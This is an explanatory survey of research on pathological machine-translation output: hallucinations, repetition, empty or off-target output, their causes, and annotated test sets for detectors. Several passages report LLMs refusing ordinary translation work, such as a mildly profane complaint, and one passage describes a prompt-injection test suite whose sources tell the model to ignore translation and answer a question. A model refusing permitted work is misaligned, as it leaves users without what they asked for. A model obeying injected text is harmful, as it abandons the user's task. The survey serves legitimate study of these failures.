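# Detecting Pathological Machine Translations: Hallucinated, Repetitive and Otherwise Degenerate Output

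## What counts as a pathological translation

A pathological translation is machine output that fails as a translation altogether, such as a fluent sentence about another subject, one phrase repeated dozens of times, a blank line, or an apology for not translating. Most mistakes by modern systems are less severe, such as a wrong word, a clumsy phrase or a missing clause in a sentence that is still recognisably a version of the original. Pathological translations are rare and often read well, so people seldom catch them by eye, and researchers have built automatic detectors for them.

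Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English system and paid professional translators to check its most suspicious output. One German sentence invites the reader to move into the rooms, open the windows with a view, breathe deeply and marvel. The system translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The German mentions no staff, but the English is faultless, so a reader who doesn't know German can't tell that anything went wrong. The system produced the same sentence from a remark about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming. From a sentence about space in a two-person van, it produced a slightly longer version that added a clean and comfortable room. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reused the hallucinations from this collection and counted the staff sentence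 104 times. Guerreiro and colleagues had obtained the data by running a real model on ordinary text kept out of its training, though Vasileva and Sim thought it looked synthetic.

### How a translation system writes

The input text is the source, and the system's output is the translation. Both consist of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words; the German-English system above had a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. The system writes one token at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the source and given the tokens it has already written. It adds a likely token to the line and repeats the step. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$ of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole line is the product of the steps:

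$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. The sequence log-probability is the average of the logarithms of these $L$ probabilities, and it roughly measures how confident the model was. One token in the vocabulary is a stop mark. The user gets an empty line if the model produces it first, and a model that never produces it keeps generating until the software cuts it off.

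Each prediction in the formula depends on the source $x$ and the words already written. The words already written are enough to keep the English grammatical. After "The staff were very", for example, "friendly" is a good guess whatever the German sentence was. Only $x$ ties the translation to the meaning of the source. The share of a prediction that comes from $x$ is the source contribution, and the translation can still be fluent when this share shrinks.

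Until recently, the standard design was the encoder-decoder model, a dedicated translation network that learns from millions of sentence pairs. The encoder turns the source into lists of numbers, and the decoder writes the translation. Attention connects the two. Before writing each token, the decoder gives every source token a weight and takes in information from each in proportion to that weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. In a sound translation, one would expect the decoder to give *Fenster* a large weight when it writes "windows". In early work on hallucination, researchers treated it as a warning sign when most of the weight was on the token that marks the end of the source sentence, since that token has little meaning of its own.

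A large language model (LLM) is a general text generator with no separate part for reading the source. It translates because the text it is continuing is a request to translate. For example, the prompt in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) named the two languages and asked for only the translation. The instruction, source and output are all part of one text. An LLM can therefore fail by ignoring the request or replying to it, which a network trained only on sentence pairs can hardly do. Most experiments on detectors date from 2021 to 2024 and used encoder-decoder models, so it matters which kind of system a result describes.

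### Scores, alarms and their arithmetic

Researchers long relied on references, which are human translations of the same source, to judge translations automatically. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count how many word or character sequences a system's translation shares with the reference. Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. The best known, COMET, computes a score from the source, the translation and the reference. Quality estimation (QE) metrics, such as COMET-QE and its successor CometKiwi, use only the source and the translation. A service that translates customers' emails has no reference translations, so Guerreiro and colleagues used reference-based scores only to estimate how well a detector could possibly do.

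A detector gives each translation a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose a system produces 1,000 translations, of which 10 are hallucinations, and the detector flags 30, including 9 of the 10. Recall, the share of hallucinations caught, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision, the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations, is 9 out of 30, or 30%. Accuracy is useless here, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time.

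Unlike recall and precision, ROC AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other translation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs. In the worst case, all 21 false alarms score higher than the nine flagged hallucinations. Each of the nine still outranks 969 harmless translations, giving 8,721 correctly ordered pairs. If the missed hallucination ranks 500th, it outranks another 500, and the ROC AUC is 9,221 / 9,900, or 0.93. A detector can therefore have a ROC AUC that looks excellent while seven in ten of its alarms are false. Precision at 90% recall, which is 30% here, shows this problem much better when hallucinations are rare.

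### The kinds of failure

Guerreiro and colleagues define a hallucination as a translation containing content that is detached from the source, and they base their taxonomy on this idea. The staff sentence is fluent but fully detached, with no relation to the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) had earlier given a more lurid example, in which a German sentence about rigorous inspections was translated as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more text of that kind.

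Guerreiro and colleagues found that many fluent hallucinations keep part of the source, and called these strongly detached. Earlier work had assumed that fluent hallucinations are always unrelated to the source. In their example, a German speaker complains that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, above all in Stockholm. The system wrote that the hotel was in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. This keeps the city, and perhaps a faint idea of public transport, but omits the complaint.

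An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that erroneously repeats words or phrases. For example, a German sentence explaining that an impossible compromise is known as an aporia was translated as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Repetition alone doesn't make a translation pathological, because the translation of a repetitive song lyric should also repeat. Oscillatory hallucinations occur in LLMs as well as encoder-decoder models. Wu and colleagues show an LLM translating a sentence about the Traders Hotel into correct Chinese and then writing a single character over and over. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 60% to 80% of the hallucinations collected from an LLM were oscillatory.

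Two professional translators labelled the same 400 outputs for Guerreiro and colleagues. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment, because the translators often differed on how much unsupported content makes a bad translation strongly detached. Results for strong detachment alone are therefore less reliable than results for the other two categories.

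The remaining kinds of pathological translation mainly omit content or leave it untranslated, rather than invent it. Output can be truncated or even empty. The same system translated a German fragment about something recorded in Brussels in June as just "Brussels". A model can also return the source untranslated, either copied word for word or lightly edited. When Wu and colleagues asked for a Chinese translation of a chat line that began "me: tbh i liked you", the model only tidied up the English.

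Off-target translation is output in a language other than the one requested. Wu and colleagues give the example of a heading, "Small arms", followed by two dates. A model asked to translate it into Japanese returned what the annotators judged to be Chinese, but the four characters it used for "small arms" are also the usual Japanese term. The two languages can be impossible to tell apart in a string this short, though they are easy to distinguish in a full sentence.

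Models sometimes refuse to translate. In an example from Vasileva and Sim, an LLM was given a user's complaint about a file that would not open, with the profanity already starred out. It replied that it did not "feel comfortable translating that particular phrase" and offered to help with a politer one. The models they examined also refused requests because of threatening language and copyrighted material. Some refusals are unrelated to such content. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) report a model responding that its input was an English sentence and that "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese".

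Finally, a model may wrap the translation in commentary. Asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one LLM explained that a numerical fraction needs no translation, then offered a written-out Japanese form in case the user wanted it. The output contains the right answer, but software that pastes the output into a web page will paste the explanation too.

### Grades of overgeneration in LLM output

Refusals and commentary don't fit well into a scheme designed for encoder-decoder models, and neither do the small, plausible additions that LLMs make, which are harder to notice. Vasileva and Sim, who work at the translation firm Language Weaver, noticed the gap when their quality estimation models gave good ratings to some translations that human translators then marked down. They use "overgeneration" as the wider term for any output beyond a translation of the source, and divide it into four grades.

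Oscillatory overgeneration is repetition. In their example, the Italian word for "wait" appears well over a hundred times. In detached overgeneration, all or nearly all of the content is absent from the source, and they include refusals and explanatory comments in this category. Partially detached output contains a passage that does not belong, such as "Certainly!" followed by an announcement of the Italian translation. Minimally detached output is fluent and largely correct but adds a couple of words.

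The last grade is their own contribution. In their leading example, an English sentence called "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a grave threat to peace, and the Dutch translation attributed the program to North Korea. The guess may well be right, but the English sentence did not name a country, and the addition could do harm in a diplomatic text. Other additions are trivial. For example, an Italian translation described a balcony's sea view as "breathtaking", which the source did not. That is a mistake, but the translation is still usable and hardly pathological.

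Additions are hard to classify because good human translators also add words, to make explicit what the foreign reader would otherwise miss. This is called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found LLMs expanding "NSW" to "New South Wales", and turning "Al's was around the corner" into Italian that says Al's *shop* was around the corner. Inserting North Korea is formally the same operation. The difference is whether the context licenses the addition, and a single sentence often doesn't contain enough context to tell. But of 59 translations in which one of Vasileva and Sim's detectors reported an addition that the annotators had not marked, only 3 were explicitation in the strict sense. Many of the others came from faulty matching of words between the two languages, or from ordinary differences in phrasing.

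### Omissions and wrong names

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) introduced the word "hallucination" to machine translation in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which later authors usually cite under the name of its co-author Katherine Lee. They applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they found by changing the source slightly and looking for a drastic change in the output. Raunak and colleagues describe a version of this procedure. The system first translates a sentence, which stays in the test only if the translation is reasonably close to the reference (an adjusted BLEU above 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1). The tester then adds a common word to the front of the source, and the system translates it again. If the new output has an adjusted BLEU below 0.01 against the first, it counts as a hallucination under perturbation.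 A natural hallucination is one that occurs when the source has not been changed.

Such a test measures detachment only indirectly. Any output that shares almost no wording with the first translation meets the second condition, so an output that stops after one word or copies the German can meet it as easily as a sentence about hotel staff. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied a similar two-step test to large multilingual models in a 2023 study, human annotators found detached content in a little over 85% of the outputs it flagged. The test is therefore a good proxy for the definition but not equivalent to it.

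The 2018 paper counted shortened outputs and copied sources as hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues excluded both to study fabrication separately from other failures, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins excluded omissions for a similar reason. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), however, still listed abrupt endings and output left in the source language among its examples of hallucinatory content. The case for exclusion is stronger. "Brussels" is a bad translation, but the word is in the source, so a method for detecting unsupported content would not flag it. Even so, the distinction was hard to maintain in practice. Vasileva and Sim found "Brussels" among the examples they had taken from the hallucination categories of the German-English collection, and objected that it was not an overgeneration.

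If a system replaces one person's name with another's, the output contains something the source does not support, and in a contract or a news report the error is serious. Guerreiro and colleagues still class wrong names and dates as translation errors rather than hallucinations, because the output is visibly a failed attempt to translate that part of the source. To support the distinction, they also report that several detection methods tended to flag the same hallucination, whereas usually only one flagged any given lesser error. This is good evidence that the distinction is useful for building detectors, though it comes from a single German-English model and does not settle how other people should use the word "hallucination".

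Others use the term quite differently. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) defines hallucination at the level of words. An extrinsic hallucination is a stretch of output with no clear grounding in the source, even a single added word such as "happily". An intrinsic hallucination gets wrong something that is in the source, as when "this is not a book" becomes "this is a book". Ji and colleagues adopted both terms for translation. Their example of the intrinsic kind is a Chinese sentence meaning that Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday, mistranslated to mean that Jerry doesn't go. Guerreiro and colleagues would not count the wrong name as a hallucination.

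Much of the disagreement depends on whether people label whole sentences or individual words. Annotators who judge a whole sentence can ask whether it is still a translation. At the word level that question doesn't arise, and a wrong surname and an invented clause are both unsupported text, differing only in length. Word-level labelling has become common. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HAT*, had professional translators mark spans in 38 language pairs. Their definition covers output which "may be fluent yet unfaithful to the source", which is broad enough to include errors that the 2022 taxonomy excludes.

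Even papers that cite the same taxonomy can use the same label for different things. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala to English, cites the earlier work for its categories but describes strongly detached output as text that keeps the topic and fabricates specific facts. Its training examples for the category are sentences with a swapped name or an altered number. A detector that does well on such sentences can find wrong names, but it may not notice when a complaint about Stockholm's ticket prices has been translated as a hotel description.

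### The source, the world and the instruction

People who say that a chatbot hallucinated generally mean that it stated something false about the world, such as a court case that never took place. A translation is judged against its source. If the source says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a correct translation says Sydney too, and one that silently changes it to Canberra is unfaithful, although true. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the world factuality and agreement with the source faithfulness. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) distinguishes the explicit reference for checking a translation, its source text, from the implicit reference for checking an answer to a question, which may be only general knowledge of the world. An explicit reference also leaves a model less room to invent, which may be why, as the 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues suggests,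 hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in tasks like summarisation.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring these uses under one formula. They take the set $C(y)$ of claims that an output $y$ makes. They then fix a reference world $W$, which holds what is to count as true, and a conflict policy $P$, which lays down what prevails when sources of information disagree. Each claim comes out true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one comes out false:

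$$\exists\, c \in C(y): \; T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

For a chatbot answering questions, $W$ is the real world. For translation, $W$ would be the content of the source text, and the policy would be that the source text overrides everything else.

The German source does not mention the staff, so it does not contradict the claim that they were friendly. Read strictly, the formula would treat that claim as unknown rather than false, and would therefore exclude the best-known kind of translation hallucination. The definition also needs a rule that the source is complete, so that anything it does not state counts as false. Liu and colleagues include such a rule in their example of a summarised news article. The rule is clearly right for translation, with some allowance for explicitation.

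The broader, chatbot-era meaning of "hallucination" has also returned to translation through work on general-purpose models. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of such models, follows a scheme that separates factuality from faithfulness and divides the latter into faithfulness to the instruction, to the context and to logic. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take their definition from this scheme and count any failure to follow the translation instruction as a hallucination, including the wrong language, an empty output or a refusal. Their 2025 paper had already divided hallucinations into instruction detachment (untranslated text and wrong languages) and source detachment (invented additions and repetition).

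They argue that the older definitions suited systems that could only translate. An LLM follows an instruction, but its tendency to predict the next likely word can override that instruction, and a definition that ignores this will miss many of the ways LLMs fail. This is hard to dispute as a description of the failures. The 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues had also found that LLM failures were mostly off-target output, overgeneration and failed attempts to translate.

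These failures do not all need the same name. An empty line makes no claims, so it cannot be a hallucination under the formula of Liu and colleagues. If a sentence should have been translated into Japanese but was accurately translated into Chinese, the source still supports every claim in the output. Both outputs are useless to the person who asked for them, and "pathological translation" describes them well enough. "Hallucination" is a more useful term if it is reserved for content detached from the source.

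The definition of hallucination also affects which model looks worst. In the collection that Wu and colleagues assembled in 2025, output in the wrong language made up 69.2% of the hallucinations from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 66.8% of those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest group was invented additions, at 68.8%. The narrower definition, which excludes output in the wrong language, would remove about two thirds of the first two models' hallucinations but keep most of Qwen3-Max's.

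## Why translation models abandon the source or repeat themselves

The words a translation model has already written can lead it away from the source. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English system on medical texts and then gave it a line from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to the deniers"). The system wrote "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" fits the source, which is a negative command. But in medical leaflets those words often begin a warning about driving, and *Ableugner* (deniers) is unlikely to appear there. The model seems to have started from the source and then completed a sentence from its training data.

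Each familiar word makes the next one more likely, so a model that has drifted away from the source is unlikely to return to it. Repetition reinforces itself in the same way. After "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of", the preceding words make another "aporia" likely. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models drift from the source and tested most of them on encoder-decoder models.

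### Exposure bias and unfamiliar text

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the tenth word of a reference translation, for example, from the source and the reference's first nine words. In use, it has to predict the tenth word from the source and its own first nine words, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Because the preceding words were always correct in training, the model may learn to rely on them too heavily.

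Wang and Sennrich looked for the effect in text unlike the training data. They tested their medical system on medical sentences and on IT texts, laws, the Koran and subtitles. Two native speakers of German judged the output, and a translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1% to 2% on medical text and 33% to 35% on the other texts.

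To find out why a bad start is so hard to undo, they computed the probability that the model gave to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence of equal length. On unfamiliar sources, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable. Once the model has begun a warning about driving, it therefore gives the rest of the warning almost as much probability as the rest of the correct translation. On medical sources, the correct translation's early advantage was much larger, so wrong starts rarely remained in the output.

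Minimum risk training avoids exposure bias by having the model write whole translations during training. For each source $x$ it draws a few candidates $\tilde{y}$, and the training lowers their expected error:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far a candidate is from the reference $y$. This method reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 33% to 26% in one system and from 35% to 29% in another. Exposure bias is thus part of the problem, but about four in five hallucinations remained. Wang and Sennrich applied the method only after ordinary training, which may have left some of the bias in place.

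### Search and the empty translation

Most encoder-decoder systems choose their output by beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step, extends them all and drops the rest. Wang and Sennrich found that wider beams produced more hallucinations, even though they examine more candidates. In the system that started at 33%, the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text was 27% with a single candidate, 33% with four and 39% with fifty. A wrong start that a narrow beam would discard can survive in a wide one, and its later words lower its probability very little.

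Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that always finds the model's most probable translation. Every added word lowers a translation's probability, so the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of 2,169 English news sentences, the most probable German translation was an empty line.

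If the model gives each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004. An empty translation contains only the end-of-sentence token, so it is more probable than the good one even if the model gives that token a probability of only 0.0001 at the first step. The effect grows with length, and the empty translation was the most probable output for nearly all sources of more than 40 tokens.

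The same system produced no empty lines when it used beam search with ten candidates. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and this made the output far better, with a score of 30.3 BLEU against 2.1 for exact search. A larger model still gave the empty line the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences. Setting a minimum length did not solve the problem, because many of the most probable translations were then less than half as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens restored normal lengths, but on a subset of the sentences exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search (36.4 BLEU against 37.0).

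### One extra word

A small change to the source can trigger a hallucination. Agarwal and colleagues inserted a single common, rare, mid-frequency or punctuation token into German sentences. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of their paper, they could make the system hallucinate on 73% of the sentences when it chose the most likely word at each step, and on 48% with beam search. These figures include truncated and copied outputs, and they come from a recurrent network, an older design. A very small Transformer, the design that most later systems share, hallucinated about 15% of the time. Adding altered sentences to the training data helped, but mainly against the kinds of token and the positions used in that training.

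Raunak and colleagues suspected that the sentences which break so easily are those the model has memorised, meaning that it translates them well only if it has seen those very pairs in training. They trained ten models on random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs and gave each pair $i$ a memorisation value:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid i \notin S]$$

$M$ is the similarity between a model's output for the pair and the reference, and $S$ is the subset that the model trained on. Each of 30 common words was then put in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others. With chrF as the similarity measure, 51 of the memorised sentences produced a hallucination at least once, compared with one of the random sentences. With BLEU, the counts were 42 and 2.

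One of the most memorised sentences was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam.", whose reference translation was "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble." A model can't work out that translation from other sentences, so it has to store it whole, and an extra word in front of the sentence may stop the model from retrieving it. This explanation is reasonable, but such sentences are also odd in form, which might make them fragile even if they weren't memorised.

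### Mismatched training data

Inserted words cannot explain hallucinations on unaltered sentences. Raunak and colleagues attributed these to training pairs whose two sentences don't belong together, which can easily happen when software collects translations from the web. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the same corpus, about 12% of the total, in four different arrangements. They then tested the resulting models on the same 21 German sentences, one of which was about an unpleasant situation to be avoided in future.

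| Mismatched pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | Output for the "unpleasant situation" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | "this is an unpleasant situation…" |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different target | 7 hallucinations | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
| 21 targets, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training target | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
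| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | "… in the past two decades, but the world has been in the past." |
| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong target, learned by heart | "that is what she said." |

A model trained on the same target paired with many different sources learns to output that target almost regardless of the input, and here it did so even for sources it had never seen. When a source is instead paired with a thousand different targets, the source no longer predicts any particular translation, and the model repeats common phrases in loops. Raunak and colleagues suggest that this second kind of noise makes the decoder unstable, though they did not study the decoder's inner workings in detail. The effects were weaker from English to German, with 10 oscillatory outputs and 2 exact copies.

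BLEU on ordinary test sentences hardly changed. From German to English it was 33.7 without the mismatched pairs and between 33.3 and 34.0 with them, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the damage. The damage can also spread, because developers often train one model on another's translations. Raunak and colleagues had their models translate a million English sentences to produce such training data. The model trained on repeated targets produced 7,280 hallucinations by an approximate automatic count, which missed most oscillatory output.

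Unlike the football sentence, most detached outputs seem to be assembled from familiar parts of the training data rather than copied whole. Guerreiro and colleagues studied a German-English system whose training data contained no deliberately added noise. Of 44 different outputs that translators had marked as fully detached, only 4 were exact copies of a training reference, but the outputs contained long stretches that occur often in the training data. Searching the training data for exact matches would therefore miss most detached outputs.

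Chance also plays a part. Guerreiro and colleagues could usually get a correct translation by having the system translate the same source again with random parts of the network switched off. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, which fits the idea that they come from the training data.

### Which parts of the source the model uses

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) proposed that a hallucinating model relies more on the words it has already written and less on the source, and tested this by forcing a model to continue from random beginnings. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) induced hallucinations by adding an unknown-word token to the start of the translation, and found that the model then largely ignored the source.

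Both experiments altered the translation. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) instead altered the source, by deleting letters, capitalising words or inserting a token at the front, and let an English-Chinese model generate its own translation. From 50,000 sentences they collected 2,200 cases in which a reasonable translation had turned into a hallucination. In one, a few misspellings in a passage about Republicans Abroad and the value of each vote led the model to translate it as a notice that administrators may keep or delete comments.

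The source contribution was slightly higher in these hallucinations, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model drew on only a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, and kept drawing on the same ones as it wrote. In a good translation, the contributions shift from word to word. They changed least in repetitive output, which makes sense because a model that takes the same information from the source at every step has little new information to guide it to the next phrase.

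The token at the end of the source, a suspected cause in earlier work, supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in the original translations. A hallucinating model therefore does not simply ignore its source. A small classifier built on the other patterns also recognised hallucinations on unaltered text, so those patterns are not just a side effect of altering the text.

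### Why LLMs fail to start translating

An LLM can also fail by never starting to translate. In 2026, Wu and colleagues traced part of the cause inside Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal state into thousands of components called features. They found 45 features that were active on most translation prompts and pushed the model's state in nearly the same direction.

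Switching off such features in one late layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points, while switching off features that pushed in scattered directions had a negligible effect. Amplifying a single feature lowered the rate for English-Chinese from 19.2% to 10.4%. It also helped with Arabic, Russian and Japanese, although Wu and colleagues had found the feature using only Chinese examples. These rates use their broad definition of hallucination. In this model, then, many failures occur on sentences the model is able to translate, because the signal to begin the task is weak. The finding carried over to a larger Gemma model but not to Meta's Llama. It also does not explain why an LLM sometimes finishes a correct translation and then repeats one character over and over.

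Extra instructions can make a small model fail more often. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) examined instructions that adapt a translation to its audience and purpose. Adding them raised the rate at which a model with 4 billion parameters failed completely from between 2.4% and 7.5% of inputs, depending on the language, to between 4.8% and 45.5%. The largest increase was in Javanese, where the model often wrote Indonesian. In other cases it answered a question that it should have translated. Larger models benefited more from the instructions, which suggests that the small model's command of some languages was too limited to handle the added context. But a short instruction can also prevent failures. In *Prompting LLMs* (2025), asking for only the translation substantially reduced added explanations, although Mixtral 8x7B still tended to write too much.

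An LLM receives the instruction and the source as one text, which an attacker can exploit. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) contains sources in which a command to ignore the translation task and answer the question is followed by a question. The small model's failures in the 2026 study show that a plain question can have the same effect without an attacker.

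Refusals come largely from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but may also make it refuse to translate harmful text. *Safety Tax* (2025) gives the example of a reasoning model that refused to provide the Spanish for a swear word after being trained on refusals. But in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), which used translation to help detect toxic text, further training on translation data lowered the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 3 in every language tested. Conventional translation services usually translate harmful text, so *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) used Google's cloud service for the unsafe 5% or so of its data and an LLM for other material.

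Safety filters can also cause empty output. *MultiSlav* (2025) counted 109 empty responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (0.55%) and 23 from Google's PaLM-2 (0.12%), both older models, and a manual check linked all of them to sensitive subjects such as drugs or explosives. Filtering also depended on the target language. "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish, but the Czech version triggered the filter. These empty responses have a different cause from the ones Stahlberg and Byrne found, and a better search method would not remove them.

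## The annotated test sets used to judge detectors

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its alarms with labels that people have given to the same translations. Collecting these labels takes a lot of work because hallucinations are so rare. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 0.2% to 2% of translations are hallucinations when the text is similar to the training data. At 0.2%, someone would have to read about 150,000 translations to find 300 hallucinations. LLMs have not made this easier. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* lists among its limitations the huge amount of text that an LLM had to translate to produce enough natural hallucinations for training.

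Researchers have therefore either provoked hallucinations, with altered sources, noisy training data or unfamiliar text, or used automatic criteria to pick out suspicious translations for people to label. Provoking them takes less work, but a detector that works on provoked hallucinations may not work as well on natural ones. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested this in *HalOmi* by weakening the link between a model's decoder and the source, multiplying the output of the attention layers that connect the two by 0.3. Annotators labelled the resulting translations by the same rules as the model's normal output. Sequence log-probability detected hallucinations better than source contribution did on normal output. Source contribution was better on the provoked translations, even after Dale and colleagues had matched the two collections for the kinds of failure they contained, so a provoked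 test set can lead a developer to choose the wrong detector.

### Collections for a single language pair

The German-English collection of Guerreiro and colleagues was the first large set of natural hallucinations with human labels. They started from 5.8 million sentence pairs, trained a model on two thirds of them and had it translate the rest. Some of the held-out pairs were mismatched, and even a good translation scores badly against a reference for another sentence, so they used a filtering program to remove doubtful pairs. This left about 1.3 million.

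They then applied ten criteria. Three were quality metrics (chrF, COMET and COMET-QE), two were yes/no rules about repetition, two used attention, and two measured the model's uncertainty (one was sequence log-probability). The tenth was a network trained to find unsupported words. For each criterion, they aimed to take the 250 worst translations and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 5,000. The criteria often picked the same translations, and the yes/no rules flagged very few, so the final set had 3,415 translations rather than the planned 5,000.

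Two professional translators, who had passed a test and attended three one-hour tutorials, marked each translation as correct or incorrect and then answered yes/no questions about specific failures. They judged 2,048 translations (60%) to be correct and found lesser errors in 1,073. The remaining 294 were hallucinations: 86 oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached. The translators agreed much less on whether a translation was correct (a kappa of 0.62) than on whether it was fully detached. The boundary between correct translations and lesser errors is therefore somewhat uncertain, but this matters little for a detector that only has to find hallucinations.

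Later papers count the hallucinations differently. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, report 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors, so 29 translations have moved from one group to the other. The likely reason is that a translation can have several labels, for example when an oscillatory hallucination also gets a name wrong, and Dale and colleagues kept only the most severe one. Vasileva and Sim selected the three hallucination categories from the same data and got 380 examples. Different papers' results for "the hallucinations" in this collection may therefore not cover exactly the same translations.

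The collection is also repetitive. The 118 fully detached hallucinations contain only 44 different texts, so one text can account for at most 75 of them. Vasileva and Sim counted 104 copies of the sentence about friendly staff, so some of those must have other labels, be variants of the sentence or be duplicate entries. Vasileva and Sim suspected synthetic data, but a real model can also repeat itself this way, as one did when Raunak and colleagues trained it on repeated targets.

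Even if the data are natural, the repetition makes the collection less varied than you would expect from its size. A detector that relies on the model's confidence may catch or miss dozens of examples together, because the model may be similarly confident each time it writes the staff sentence. This is less of a problem for methods that compare the source with the translation, since the German sentences differ.

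Xu and colleagues built two smaller collections from text unlike their models' training data, using TED talks for English to Chinese and European Union law for German to English. They selected most of the translations for low BLEU, low COMET or low similarity in meaning to the source, and added about 50 random ones for each language pair. Three bilingual annotators chose among five labels, of which only "detached hallucination" counted as a hallucination. It applied to translations with large segments unrelated to the source, so it covers both full and strong detachment. The annotators gave this label to 111 of the 408 Chinese translations (27%) and 189 of the 423 English ones (45%).

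Xu and colleagues acknowledged that hallucinations are much rarer in practice. They ran three of their detectors on 10,000 ordinary news sentences and checked the 20 translations that each detector ranked as most suspicious. Only 7 to 9 of each 20 were hallucinations.

### More languages: HalOmi and HAT

HalOmi made it possible to check whether findings from German and English hold for other languages. Dale and colleagues generated the translations with the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's encoder-decoder model for 200 languages, partly because they expected that version to hallucinate the most. They paired English with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). They also included Spanish with Yoruba, a pair missing from the model's training data. The dataset covers both directions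 of each pair, for a total of 18 translation directions.

The source texts were clean sentences from a standard test collection and, for 13 of the directions, comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Dale and colleagues selected 2,865 translations, between 144 and 197 per direction. They drew 747 at random, 1,125 with a bias towards those that eight metrics and detectors rated as suspicious, and 993 from the worst-rated. Wu and colleagues give the size of HalOmi as 5,247, perhaps because their figure includes the provoked translations.

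The annotators marked individual words. A word in the translation counts as hallucinated if nothing in the source corresponds to it. Under the guidelines, it is a mistranslation instead if it belongs to the same category of meaning as a source word, has a semantic connection to one, or can be linked to one by a reasonable theory that the annotator can think of. One surname in place of another would therefore not count as a hallucination, which agrees with the German-English taxonomy.

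Each sentence then gets one of four grades:

| Grade | Hallucinated words in the translation |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Word-level | One or two |
| Partial | At least three, but not all |
| Full | All, except perhaps one or two |

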